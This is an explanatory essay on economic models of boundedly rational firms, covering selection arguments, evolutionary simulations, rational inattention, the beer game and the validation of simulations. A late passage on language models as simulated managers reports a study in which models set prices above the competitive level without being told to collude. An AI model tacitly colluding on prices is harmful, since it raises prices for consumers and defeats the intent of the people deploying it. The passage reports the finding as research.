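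The members of a real coalition can also make deals. Suppose the furniture company has three equally powerful divisions, for homes, offices and hotels. A new depot would gain the home division $5 million and cost each of the others $1 million. A new showroom would gain the hotel division $5 million and also cost each of the others $1 million. If the divisions vote on each proposal separately, both proposals fail two to one. If the home and hotel divisions agree to support each other, both proposals pass. The home and hotel divisions each gain $4 million, and the office division loses $2 million. Levinthal and Pham's model leaves out vote trading. To include it, a modeller would have to specify who approaches whom, what they offer, and whether the hotel division keeps its promise once it has its showroom.

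Members may also hide what they know. In de Vries's model, head office has incomplete information about the departments' slack, but the departments follow fixed rules and don't try to mislead it. A real production manager who could save $10 a sofa may keep quiet about it, because head office might respond by lowering next year's cost target. The department-store buyer whom Cyert and March studied had a similar reason to forecast low sales. A simulated manager needs beliefs about how head office will react in order to conceal things on purpose. De Vries's model doesn't include such beliefs, and neither do the models in which colleagues learn together.

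Changes in preferences are even harder to model. A division in Levinthal and Pham's model may change which yardstick it supports, but it always wants the best result for itself. Cohen and colleagues described a deeper change, in which an organisation discovers what it wants by acting. A furniture maker might start using recycled wood because it is cheap, attract employees who care about waste, and later keep using it when it costs more. A modeller could write a rule that changes the firm's goals in this way, but it would then be unclear how to judge the firm's performance, because keeping the recycled wood would count as a failure by its original goals and a success by its new ones.

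## Why not model firms as optimisers?

Economists usually treat the firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit, which avoids having to model bargains, secrets and changing goals. Many accept that real managers can't maximise profit. Some argue that competition removes firms that don't maximise, so the survivors behave as if they did. Others treat limited information and attention as costs, so a firm still makes the best choice once it counts those costs.

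### Does competition leave only maximisers?

Alchian (1950) gave an early version of the argument from competition in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be found later, although none of them chose it for that reason. If the petrol stations move to another road, the economist can predict the new traffic too.

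Alchian claimed only that a firm needs a positive profit to survive. It therefore has to do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't have to do as well as possible. It may also survive by luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that its managers knew what they were doing.

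Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that managers may act from habit or even at random, but firms whose behaviour happens to match informed maximisation will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. He concluded that this natural selection helps to justify treating firms as maximisers. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls this the extreme form of the argument.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). As he recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), his models of an evolving industry showed that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One is that firms keep doing what made them successful, since selection can't spread a good method unless the firms that profit from it stick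 to it. If a hundred firms each chose one of ten production methods at random every year, about ten would choose the best method, make money and expand, but most of those ten would choose something worse the next year.

Selection also has to work faster than conditions change. If two firms start with equal sales, and one grows by 6% a year and the other by 5%, the slower-growing firm still has a third of their combined sales after 73 years.

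Even if selection is complete, it has tested firms only under past conditions. The department-store buyer who divided costs by 0.6 was maximising profit if a 1% rise in price lost the store 2.5% of its sales. Suppose competition had removed every store with a different rule, and customers then became more sensitive to price, so that a 1% rise lost 3% of sales. A maximiser would cut the price of an item that cost $12 from $20 to $18, but the surviving stores would still charge about $20. Economists often use the theory of the firm to predict responses to such changes, and the argument from selection supports these predictions least.

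### Can competition favour firms that don't maximise?

When a market has only a few sellers, a firm can sometimes earn more by not trying to maximise profit. Armstrong and Huck point out that a company may gain from an over-optimistic chief executive because of how its rivals respond. In the simple market for cans, where each case costs $40 to make, two maximisers produce 20,000 cases each and earn $400,000 each. Suppose one firm appoints a manager who wrongly believes that a case costs $25, and its rival knows about the mistake. The manager makes 30,000 cases, the rival cuts back to 15,000, and the price is $55, so the manager's firm earns $450,000.

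| | Profit against a maximiser | Profit against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | $400,000 | $225,000 |
| Overconfident firm | $450,000 | $250,000 |

The overconfident firm earns more than a maximiser would against either kind of rival, so competition would favour overconfidence, even though two overconfident firms earn less than two maximisers. This advantage depends on the rival noticing the overconfidence and changing its output in response. If the rival kept making 20,000 cases, the overconfident firm would make 27,500 and earn only about $344,000.

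Luck can also distort selection. *Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and on luck that persists from one period to the next. When extreme luck is common enough, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can favour less skilled firms. In a 1994 model by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early.

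These models show what can happen but not how often. Armstrong and Huck think the argument from competition has much merit for many kinds of error, and that some failings common among consumers, such as procrastination, are less plausible in firms. The argument seems strongest for large, repeated mistakes in a stable market with many competitors.

### An economy without optimisers

When Winter reviewed Cyert and March's 1963 book, he noticed that they had described firms carefully but said little about what happens to an industry made up of such firms. His own models dealt with industries, but he had chosen their firms' rules mainly for mathematical convenience. He and Richard Nelson combined the two approaches in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982).

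They used one of their simulations to challenge Robert Solow's famous 1957 account of American growth from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. Solow treated the economy as if it had a single production function, a formula for the most output that given amounts of labour and capital can produce. He assumed that, under competition, labour and capital were each paid what their last unit added to output. He attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour to technical change and the rest to additional capital.

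Nelson and Winter's simulated economy has no such function. It works as follows.

1. Each firm has a production method that needs fixed amounts of labour and capital per unit of output, and it uses all its capital.
2. The wage rises as firms' total demand for labour grows.
3. A firm that earns at least 16% on its capital keeps its method. A firm that earns less searches for a similar method or copies another firm's, and switches if the new method would be more profitable at the current wage.
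4. Firms invest what remains of their profits after dividends, so profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink.

With suitable settings, output per worker, capital per worker and wages in the simulated economy rose broadly as they had in Solow's data. The economy also replaced labour with machines as wages rose, although no firm had worked out the best combination. Higher wages pushed some firms' return on capital below 16%, which led them to search for new methods, and methods that saved labour were more likely to pass the profit test.

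Nelson and Winter chose settings that would bring their simulation close to the historical record, so the match is weak evidence that real firms start to search at a 16% return, or at any fixed return. They also fitted a standard Cobb-Douglas production function to the simulated totals, and it fitted very closely even though the simulated firms don't optimise. A close fit to real data therefore can't show that firms optimise, though it is often taken to.

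Simon gave a simpler reason for the close fit in his Nobel lecture. One version of the Cobb-Douglas function is output = A × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, where A is the state of technology. Suppose wages are always 70% of the value of output and income from capital is the rest. If hours worked grow by 1% a year, hourly wages by 2% and capital by 3%, and the return on capital is constant, both kinds of income grow by about 3%, and so does output. In the function, labour and capital contribute 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6% to this growth, and technical change, measured as growth in A, makes up the remaining 1.4%. The function fits because the value of output equals the income paid to labour and capital, however the firms chose their methods.

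Simon argued that a rule of thumb explains the pattern of executive pay more easily than maximisation does. Top executives earn more in larger companies, but their pay rises much more slowly than company size. This would happen if custom fixed the ratio between managers' pay and their direct subordinates' pay. If every manager has five subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them, a company five times as large has one more level and pays its head 50% more. Simon objected that a maximising model could produce the pattern only with special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed.

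### Simple forecasts in a changing economy

Silverberg and Verspagen (1995) credit Nelson and Winter with giving evolutionary economics the formal theory it had lacked. Later modellers extended the approach to whole economies with business cycles. In a model that Giovanni Dosi, Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini published in 2010, some firms develop and sell machines, and others buy them to make consumer goods. The consumer-goods firms have to forecast demand before they decide how much to produce and invest.

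Economists who assume optimisation usually give firms rational expectations, meaning that the firms' forecasts match the predictions of the economist's own model. John Muth proposed this in 1961, soon after working with Simon on the linear rule for factories. Simon found this ironic, because he regarded that rule as a form of satisficing, while Muth saw it as a pattern for rational behaviour under uncertainty.

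In 2020 Dosi, Joseph Stiglitz and three colleagues compared forecasting rules in an evolving economy with new technologies and sudden changes. Neither the firms nor the economy did better when firms replaced simple, short-sighted forecasts with more sophisticated learning rules. Corno, Dosi and Marengo (2025), in *Behaviours and Learning in Complex Evolving Economies*, continue this research on heuristics (rules of thumb) as a foundation for models of whole economies.

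A simple forecast can be more accurate than a long average when demand changes. Suppose a furniture maker sells about 100 sofas a month, and random variation typically moves sales by 10. Forecasting that next month's sales will equal this month's typically misses by 14, because both months vary, whereas using the average of all past sales misses by little more than 10. But if demand drops to 60 after twenty months, the simple forecast recovers after one month, while the average is still 20 too high after another twenty.

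A good statistician would notice a drop of 40 and discard the old figures, but a drop of 10 would be harder to tell from chance. By the time the statistician was sure, demand might have changed again. The 2020 result therefore depends on how often the simulated economy changes and on which sophisticated rules the researchers tried. It doesn't show that better forecasting is useless to a firm in a stable market.

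### Treating communication as a cost

Economists can also keep optimisation and add the cost of information to the problem. The optimal stopping calculation does this for a seller who pays to see each offer. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner did it for organisations in their theory of teams, set out in a 1972 book. The members of a team share a goal but know different things. The theorist looks for the best rule for each member and works out which messages are worth sending.

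Suppose a furniture company has two sales managers in different cities. Each receives one offer a week for a large order, equally likely to be $16,000 or $30,000. The factory can fill one order for $10,000, but a second costs $25,000 because of overtime. If the managers can't talk, each should accept only $30,000 offers, and the company earns $16,250 a week on average. If they can talk, they should also accept one order when both offers are $16,000. This raises the average to $17,750, so a weekly phone call is worth up to $1,500.

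Simon welcomed team theory because real features of organisations, such as specialised decision-making, emerge from its calculations. But the mathematics is so hard that the theory remained limited to miniature organisations. The two sales managers in the example have four possible rules each, so there are 16 combinations to compare. If there were ten managers, and each needed a rule for which of ten possible offers to accept, the theorist would have to compare about 10³⁰ combinations or find a shortcut.

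### Who should know what?

In 2000 Luis Garicano found a more manageable way to explain a firm's structure by the cost of knowledge. In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass unusual ones to managers, so the firm doesn't have to train everyone to deal with rare problems.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share F of them, and a manager spends a fraction h of a day on each question. The number of workers one manager can help is then:

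n = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − F)]

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes a tenth of the manager's day, one manager can support 50 workers. If better communication halves the time per question, the manager can support 100. The firm could instead keep 50 workers per manager and train them to solve only 60% of their problems. Faster communication can therefore lead a firm to rely more on its managers, while cheaper training leads it to rely more on its workers.

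Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg tested the theory on French manufacturers in 2015. They sorted each firm's employees into layers by occupation and treated pay as a sign of knowledge. Firms that grew a little without adding a layer raised average pay in every existing layer. Firms that grew substantially tended to add a layer, and average pay in their existing layers fell. The theory predicts this fall if new managers take over the hardest problems.

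This result is impressive because one might expect a growing firm to raise everyone's pay. But if a firm promotes its best-paid supervisors into the new layer, the average pay of the remaining supervisors falls even though nobody's knowledge has changed. A firm could also arrive at such a structure by trial and error. The data give stronger support to the idea that firms economise on knowledge than to the idea that they do so optimally.

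### Paying attention

Christopher Sims proposed in 2003 that people can't use all the information in front of them, so they choose what to attend to. In models of this idea, called rational inattention, a decision-maker gives up some payoff for every reduction in uncertainty. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that, with the usual measure of uncertainty and options that look equally good beforehand, the best plan produces choices that follow the softmax rule from the bandit model. The options' true values replace beliefs, and λ, the payoff given up per unit of information, replaces the exploration parameter. The decision-maker sometimes picks the worse option because avoiding every mistake would mean giving up too much payoff.

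Suppose a furniture maker has two possible suppliers. One would save it $2,000, but the owner doesn't know which and thinks each is equally likely. If the cost of information, λ, is $1,000 per nat, finding out for certain which supplier is cheaper costs $693.

| How much she investigates | Chance of choosing the better supplier | Cost of information | Average gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | $0 | $1,000 |
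| The best amount | 88% | $328 | $1,434 |
| Until she is certain | 100% | $693 | $1,307 |

If $4,000 were at stake, she should investigate until she had a 98% chance of being right. The theory therefore predicts that managers know more about things that affect their profits more. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Saten Kumar found such a pattern in a survey of New Zealand firms. Managers disagreed widely about inflation, even past inflation, but their beliefs varied with their incentives to collect and process information.

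This finding fits both rational inattention and problemistic search, because a manager who looks up inflation only after rising costs have hurt profits will also know more about it when it matters more. As in other tests for satisficing, the most informative firms would be those whose profits are still above target when inflation becomes more important to them.

### How long should a manager think about how long to think?

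The owner can find the best amount of investigation only if she knows that $2,000 is at stake, how likely each supplier is to be better and what information costs. Finding this out also takes effort. Working out the best amount of effort to spend on that is a third problem, and so on without end. Winter raised this regress objection in his 1964 paper, pointing out that choosing the best information requires information. Simon similarly complained that such theories only add to the calculations. A manager who couldn't work out the demand for a product now also has to work out the costs and benefits of estimating it more accurately.

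One reply is that the later problems matter less and less. Suppose the owner skips the calculation and always investigates until she is 90% sure. Her average gain is $1,432, only $2 below the best possible. But if just $500 is at stake, the same rule leaves her with $82, compared with $281 for the best amount of investigation and $250 for picking a supplier at random. The reply therefore works for decisions of similar importance, but a manager who faces both large and small ones still needs a way to tell them apart.

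In 1991 Barton Lipman showed how a mathematical model can include the whole regress, with every level of deciding how to decide, and still have a consistent solution. This helps theorists write down such a model, but it doesn't give the owner a way to find the solution.

Ariel Rubinstein, an economic theorist, suggested another way out of the regress in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1997). According to Daniel Friedman's review of the book, also titled *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), Rubinstein thought that people might apply routines without much thought but select them very carefully. Daniel Friedman found it more plausible that routines develop through learning or evolution. That would stop the regress, because nobody has to calculate the best routine. But an economist who then assumes that learning or evolution has produced the best routine is again relying on the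 argument from competition and its conditions.

### When a simple rule does better

Simple rules can also beat optimisation, even if thinking takes no time or effort. An optimising manager has to estimate how the world works from past data, and a detailed model may fit chance patterns that won't recur. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared fourteen methods of optimising an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally among the available assets. None of the fourteen was consistently better on new data. Dividing the money equally avoids estimation errors because it doesn't use past data, though it also gives up any useful information in them.

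In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found something similar in firms' customer records. Managers wanted to know which customers were still active, so they could stop sending catalogues to the others. Managers at an airline and a clothing retailer classed customers as inactive if they had not bought anything for nine months. The researchers compared such rules with a statistical model that estimated each customer's buying rate and chance of having left.

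| Business | Correct with the managers' rule | Correct with the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Online music shop | 77% | 77% |

The managers' rule used only the date of a customer's last purchase, but its success doesn't mean that any simple rule would work. Experienced managers had chosen the nine-month cutoff, and a newcomer who chose two months might have written off many good customers. A different statistical model might also have beaten the rule. Still, the comparison shows that a method that is optimal under its own assumptions can perform worse than a rule of thumb in a real business, so rules of thumb are not always an inferior substitute for optimisation.

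Simple rules are most likely to outperform optimisation when managers have little data, or when the future differs from the past in ways that make detailed estimates misleading. With plenty of data and stable conditions, estimation errors shrink and optimisation becomes more attractive. Managers still have to judge which situation their firm is in, whichever approach they use.

### What should replace the optimiser?

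Optimisation has the practical advantage that once modellers have specified a firm's goal, options and information, they usually have little freedom left in choosing its behaviour. In *O Docta Simplicitas!*, a review of Rubinstein's book, Shalizi observes that there may be only one best choice but many satisficing procedures. Modellers who reject optimisation therefore have to choose among many rules, and may choose one that gives the result they want. *Bounded-Rationality Models* likewise argues that standard economics keeps "compelling advantages" over its boundedly rational rivals, and calls for theorists and experimenters to work more closely together.

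Some economists keep the term "bounded rationality" but say little about how people decide. In *The Problem With Bounded Rationality*, Foss (2001) criticises transaction cost economics for this. That theory explains why firms do some things themselves instead of buying them from others. Its best-known theorist, Oliver Williamson, argued that contracts can't cover every eventuality because people can't foresee them all. Foss objects that the theory uses bounded rationality for little except explaining why contracts are incomplete. In a later essay, *Bounded Rationality and Economic Organization* (Foss, 2007), he adds that Sah and Stiglitz use the term for whatever makes people misjudge projects, while team theorists use it for whatever limits how fast people process information.

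A model of the firm doesn't always have to explain why managers make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz could work out the effect of requiring a second manager to approve a project without knowing why managers misjudge projects. But a modeller does need to know why if the firm's structure affects how carefully its managers judge.

Foss makes the same complaint about Nelson and Winter, who he thinks were more interested in firms' routines than in how individuals think. He would rather start from the biases psychologists have found in people's judgement. In reply to similar criticism, Winter said that he and Nelson had based routines on individuals' habits and skills, and that economists' ignorance of how large organisations behave matters more than their ignorance of individuals.

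Rubinstein and Simon disagreed about whether theorists should wait for such knowledge. Rubinstein's book relaxes one assumption of perfect rationality at a time, for example by giving people imperfect memories or penalising complicated strategies, and works out what follows. He invited Simon to criticise it and printed the criticism in the last chapter. Simon objected that economists had enough models, writing that "we need evidence that will tell us which models are worth building". Rubinstein answered that economic models are like models in mathematical logic and are meant to establish "linkages" between ideas people use in everyday thinking.

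Daniel Friedman thought Simon had the stronger case, although he expected experiments to go better with a wider range of models. Rubinstein's defence is reasonable for a model that shows only what would follow if people had imperfect memories. It doesn't extend to using the same model to predict how a furniture company will respond to a tax, because that prediction also depends on what the company's managers actually remember.

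## How can a model of a boundedly rational firm be checked?

Before using a model to predict how a furniture company will respond to a tax, people can check whether the program matches its description, whether other researchers can rebuild it, whether its simulated managers make decisions the way real ones do, and whether its predictions hold for data the modeller hadn't seen.

Modellers can often find mistakes in a program by running a case with a known answer. For example, NK landscapes with ten fully interdependent choices should have about 93 peaks on average. A program that finds an average of 60 contains a mistake, even if its other results look plausible.

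Successful predictions are weak evidence of how managers decide, because different rules can lead to the same result. Suppose a sofa costs $300 to make and sells for $500, and both figures have risen by 3% a year for a decade. One modeller assumes the company adds 3% to last year's price, and another assumes it divides the cost by 0.6. Both correctly predict a price of $515 for next year. But if the government adds a tax of $30 a sofa, and the company treats it as a cost, the first modeller still predicts $515 while the second predicts $565. Cyert and March's department-store predictions were more informative about the buyer's rules because the researchers had also watched the buyer at work.

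### Rebuilding someone else's model

In 1996 Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen tried to use a different program, Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, to reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. They distinguished three degrees of agreement between programs: identical numbers, results with the same statistical distribution, or only the same relationships, such as more peaks when K is higher. Small details can affect how closely two programs agree. Axelrod's program picked who acted next at random, so one agent might act twice before another acted at all, whereas in Sugarscape every agent acted once per round.

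They compared the programs over 40 runs, which may be too few to reveal a difference. Suppose firms reach 70% of the best possible performance in one program and 72% in the other, and single runs typically vary by 10 points. A standard test has only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting this difference with 40 runs of each program, but will almost certainly detect it with 1,000. Finding "no significant difference" after a few runs is therefore weak evidence that two programs perform equally well.

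Rebuilding a model from its description is a better check than rerunning the original code, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. This is how Chanda and Miller discovered that March's article on organisational learning didn't fully match his program. In 2006, a group of ecologists led by Volker Grimm proposed a standard format, ODD (overview, design concepts, details), to make descriptions more complete. Its headings prompt authors to state details such as the order in which agents act and their starting values.

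Researchers can also use statistical model checking, in which they choose how precise an average should be and a program repeats the simulation until the average is that precise. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated economy in which each island represents a technology. Workers produce on an island they know, move to one they hear is better, or leave to look for a new one. The researchers reorganised the original code but kept its random draws in the same order, so that the model would behave as before.

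They confirmed that the economy grew fastest when workers had about a 10% chance per period of leaving to explore. They also compared seven pairs of settings and found that final output differed in six. But they measured output as a natural logarithm and accepted 95% confidence intervals up to 1 wide, so the top of an interval could be 2.7 times the bottom. When workers carried more than a little of their past skill to new islands, as they do in the model's default version, results varied too much to reach even this precision. The method also measures only the program's average behavior, so extra runs can't show whether real firms search for technologies in this way.

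### Does each rule make sense on its own?

A modeller can make any simulated firm fail by giving its managers foolish rules. Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, proposed a test of "intended rationality" to guard against this. The modeller first checks that each department's rule works in the simple setting that suits it. If all the rules pass but the whole firm does badly, the cause is the way the rules interact.

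Morecroft's example comes from a seller of office equipment. Its salespeople work more overtime when they miss their sales target. Their managers set the target 5% above an average of past sales that adjusts over about a year. Morecroft then increased the time needed to make a sale from 60 hours to 90.

He first ran the overtime rule with a fixed target. When sales dropped by a third, the salespeople raised their overtime from 10% to almost 40% of normal hours, mostly within two months, which brought sales back to about 85% of their old level. He then ran the target rule with overtime held at 10%. The managers lowered the target gradually, and within a year it had fallen by more than 60% of the drop in sales. Both rules are reasonable responses to a harder market.

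The full model adds the effect of long hours and missed targets on motivation. Overtime at first hides part of the fall in sales, so the managers lower the target more slowly than in the separate test. The salespeople keep working long hours and become discouraged. By month ten they achieve less than a motivated sales force would in normal hours. Sales keep falling until month 20, when the target is low enough to relieve the pressure. If a sale takes only 20% longer, none of this happens, and the two rules work well together.

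Morecroft concluded that the managers' rule fails because it assumes pressure makes people sell more. The company could therefore make a specific change, such as having managers consider motivation when they set targets. But the test doesn't show that real managers use these rules. Morecroft based his rules on interviews and discussions with people in the business, who may not make decisions the way they describe.

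### Putting people inside the simulated firm

Company records aren't enough to check a model's decision rules, because they show what people decided but not why. In *Testing Behavioral Simulation Models by Direct Experiment*, Sterman (1986) proposed replacing a simulated manager with a person. The person gets the same information and goals in the same simulated firm, but may decide however they like. The researcher then estimates which rule best describes the person's decisions.

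*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports an experiment in which 49 people, including economists and company presidents, managed the whole machine-making industry of a simulated economy. The industry needed machines too, so its own orders added to the demand it had to meet. Outside demand rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and stayed there. The average gap between demand and capacity was 31 times as large as under the best strategy. Most players ordered far too much, then stopped ordering, and then ran short again.

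Sterman found that a simple rule accounted for 85% of the variation in the players' orders, and he applied Morecroft's test to it. When he removed the effect of the industry's orders on demand, a simulated manager with the players' average settings adjusted smoothly to the increase. When he restored that effect, the same manager produced large cycles like those of the players.

### The beer game

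Sterman's best-known experiment used the Beer Distribution Game, in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player fills orders from the customer below and orders beer from the supplier above. The beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive for everyone but the factory. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

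*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), published as a journal article in 1989, analysed 11 teams of students and executives over about 36 weeks. Consumers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

| Position | Average peak order, cases a week | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
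| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | – | $2,028 | $204 |

To explain these orders, Sterman proposed a rule that we can write as:

order = expected demand + α × [(desired stock − stock) + β × (desired amount on order − amount on order)]

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The number α is the share of a shortage the player tries to make up each week, and β is how fully they account for beer they have ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimated both for each player. On average, α was 0.26 and β was 0.34, and the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders.

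Suppose a player expects to sell eight cases a week, and wants 12 in stock and 32 on order. They have no stock and owe customers eight cases, so they are 20 short of the stock they want. But they already have 52 cases on order, 20 more than they want, which makes up the shortage. A player who fully counts the beer on order (β = 1) orders eight cases. With the average α and β, a player orders about 11, and one who ignores the beer on order (β = 0) orders about 13. The last two players keep ordering extra every week until the beer arrives, and then they have too much.

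One factory player with a β of 0 and an α of 0.65 raised orders from 4 to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory player, with a β of about 1, kept the factory's orders steadier than the distributor's, which also reached 50.

The benchmark in the table comes from the same rule with its best settings, in which players take full account of beer on order and correct the whole shortage at once. So the teams' costs were ten times higher because of how they used the rule, and a rule this simple can do well. The lowest possible cost may be below the benchmark, since the game is too complicated to solve exactly.

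Afterwards, most players blamed the consumers. When Sterman asked them to draw consumer demand, they typically drew a large rise followed by a collapse, although demand had changed only once. They also thought that better forecasts would have helped. Croson and Donohue (2006) tested a similar idea in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* by telling every player how demand was distributed. Orders still varied more further up the supply chain.

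The estimated rule predicts costs less accurately than weekly orders. When Sterman simulated the teams using each player's own settings, the simulated costs accounted for only 40% of the differences in actual costs. He had to discard 37 of the 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, which he says slightly biased the sample towards teams that understood the game.

The game also doesn't show that real managers forget what they have ordered, and Sterman himself found it hard to believe that they do. He suggested that the problem arises between firms, because each can see its own orders but not its competitors'. If ten developers each see a shortage of 1,000 flats and each start building 500, the city will end up with 4,000 too many, even though every developer keeps perfect records. Sterman also pointed out in 1986 that a match between the players' behaviour and the model's leaves the rest of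 the model untested. People may behave as the modeller expected in a simulated firm that is unlike any real one.

### Do players learn to do better?

In *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War*, Langley, Paich and Sterman had 253 people, mostly business students, each run one of two firms selling a new product in a fast-growing market. Many cut prices when they should have raised them, and vice versa. Their prices would have been close to optimal in a market that had already settled down, so, like Morecroft's sales managers, they were using a sensible approach in the wrong setting.

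In Langley and colleagues' experiment, each person played five games and learned little, but Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly at the beer game with practice. The results may differ because each of Langley and colleagues' games had a different pattern of demand. If people learn when conditions repeat, a rule estimated from beginners will exaggerate the mistakes of a manager who has ordered the same goods for ten years. The rule may be more accurate for a manager launching a new product.

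### Language models as members of a firm

Researchers have also begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as simulated decision-makers. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. That year, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave language models bandit problems and found that most explored too little, often abandoning the best option after early bad results, much as head office dropped its risky division. Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT for 18 biases known from research on human decisions and found human-like behaviour in nearly half of the tests.

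Language models therefore resemble people only partly, and the resemblance may change with the model and its instructions. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. A modeller who wants to use a language model as a manager should first compare it with people in the same task, for example by estimating its α and β in the beer game. The modeller would need to disguise the game, because textbooks explain it and the language model may have learned the answer from them. Even if the language model closely matched people in the beer game, that wouldn't show that it sets prices or hires staff as they do.

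### Forecasting a real project

The Virtual Design Team, a simulation developed at Stanford University, predicts how well a particular engineering project and its members will perform. *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* (1999) explains that it represents how members process information, communicate and coordinate. The user enters the tasks, the people responsible and who reports to whom. Simulated engineers then work through their in-trays. When they hit a problem, they ask a supervisor, who may tell them to redo the work, patch it or carry on. If the supervisor is too busy to answer, they eventually decide for themselves.

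An ordinary project plan can miss much of this work. Suppose two engineers have 960 hours of design work and together work 80 hours a week, so the plan allows 12 weeks. If they also spend 240 hours redoing faulty work, 240 in meetings and answering questions, and 160 waiting for decisions, they need 20 weeks.

The best-known forecast concerned a satellite launch vehicle that Lockheed was developing in the 1990s. By the developers' account, the simulation predicted that an outside contractor responsible for the cables would be overloaded, causing delays and risks to quality. The managers didn't change their plan, and the cable work ran late.

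Correctly forecasting a delay is weak evidence that the simulation works, since many large projects are late. Correctly naming the group that will cause the delay is stronger evidence. If eight groups were equally likely to cause it, a guess would be right one time in eight. But one successful forecast isn't enough to show how often the simulation is right. To measure that, the developers would have to record every forecast before the work began and later publish the failures as well as the successes.

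Forecasts become harder to check once managers trust them enough to act on them. If Lockheed had given the contractor more staff and the cables had arrived on time, nobody could have said whether the extra staff had prevented a delay or the forecast had been wrong. *A Trajectory for Validating Computational Emulation Models of Organizations* (Thomsen, Levitt and colleagues, 1999) recommends checking such a simulation in a sequence of steps, each evaluating something different. Checking forecasts that managers don't act on is a useful step before checking ones they do act on.

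The title of Levitt and Kunz (2002), *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, shows the developers' ambition. But how often a team makes mistakes, or how long its supervisor takes to reply, may differ from one project to the next, whereas bridge engineers can measure the strength of steel in a laboratory and use the figure for many bridges.

### Does a simple model have to predict?

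Most models of boundedly rational firms make no forecast for any particular company. Their defenders can say that a simple model is meant to clarify an argument. Levinthal, for example, used an NK model to show that firms with the same search rule can end up permanently different. This required a correct program and clear assumptions, but no data on real firms. Details of an actual industry would have made it harder to see why the firms differed.

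This is a good defence of a claim about what can happen, but not of a claim that real firms do behave this way, or of advice that managers should explore less or reorganise their departments. Those need evidence that real firms resemble the simulated ones in the respects that produce the result.

That evidence can be a correct prediction of the direction of a change, which even a simple model can make. If beer-game players overorder because they neglect beer they have ordered but not yet received, a screen that adds it to their stock and shows a single total should lower their costs. An experimenter can test this without forecasting the exact costs. A close fit to past data, as with the model of the can industry, would be weaker evidence.

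A project manager deciding whether to hire another cable engineer, however, needs an estimate of how many weeks of delay the hire would prevent. If the engineer costs $60,000 and each week of delay costs $20,000, hiring pays only if it saves more than three weeks. The manager can't make that decision from a model that shows only that extra staff reduce delays.
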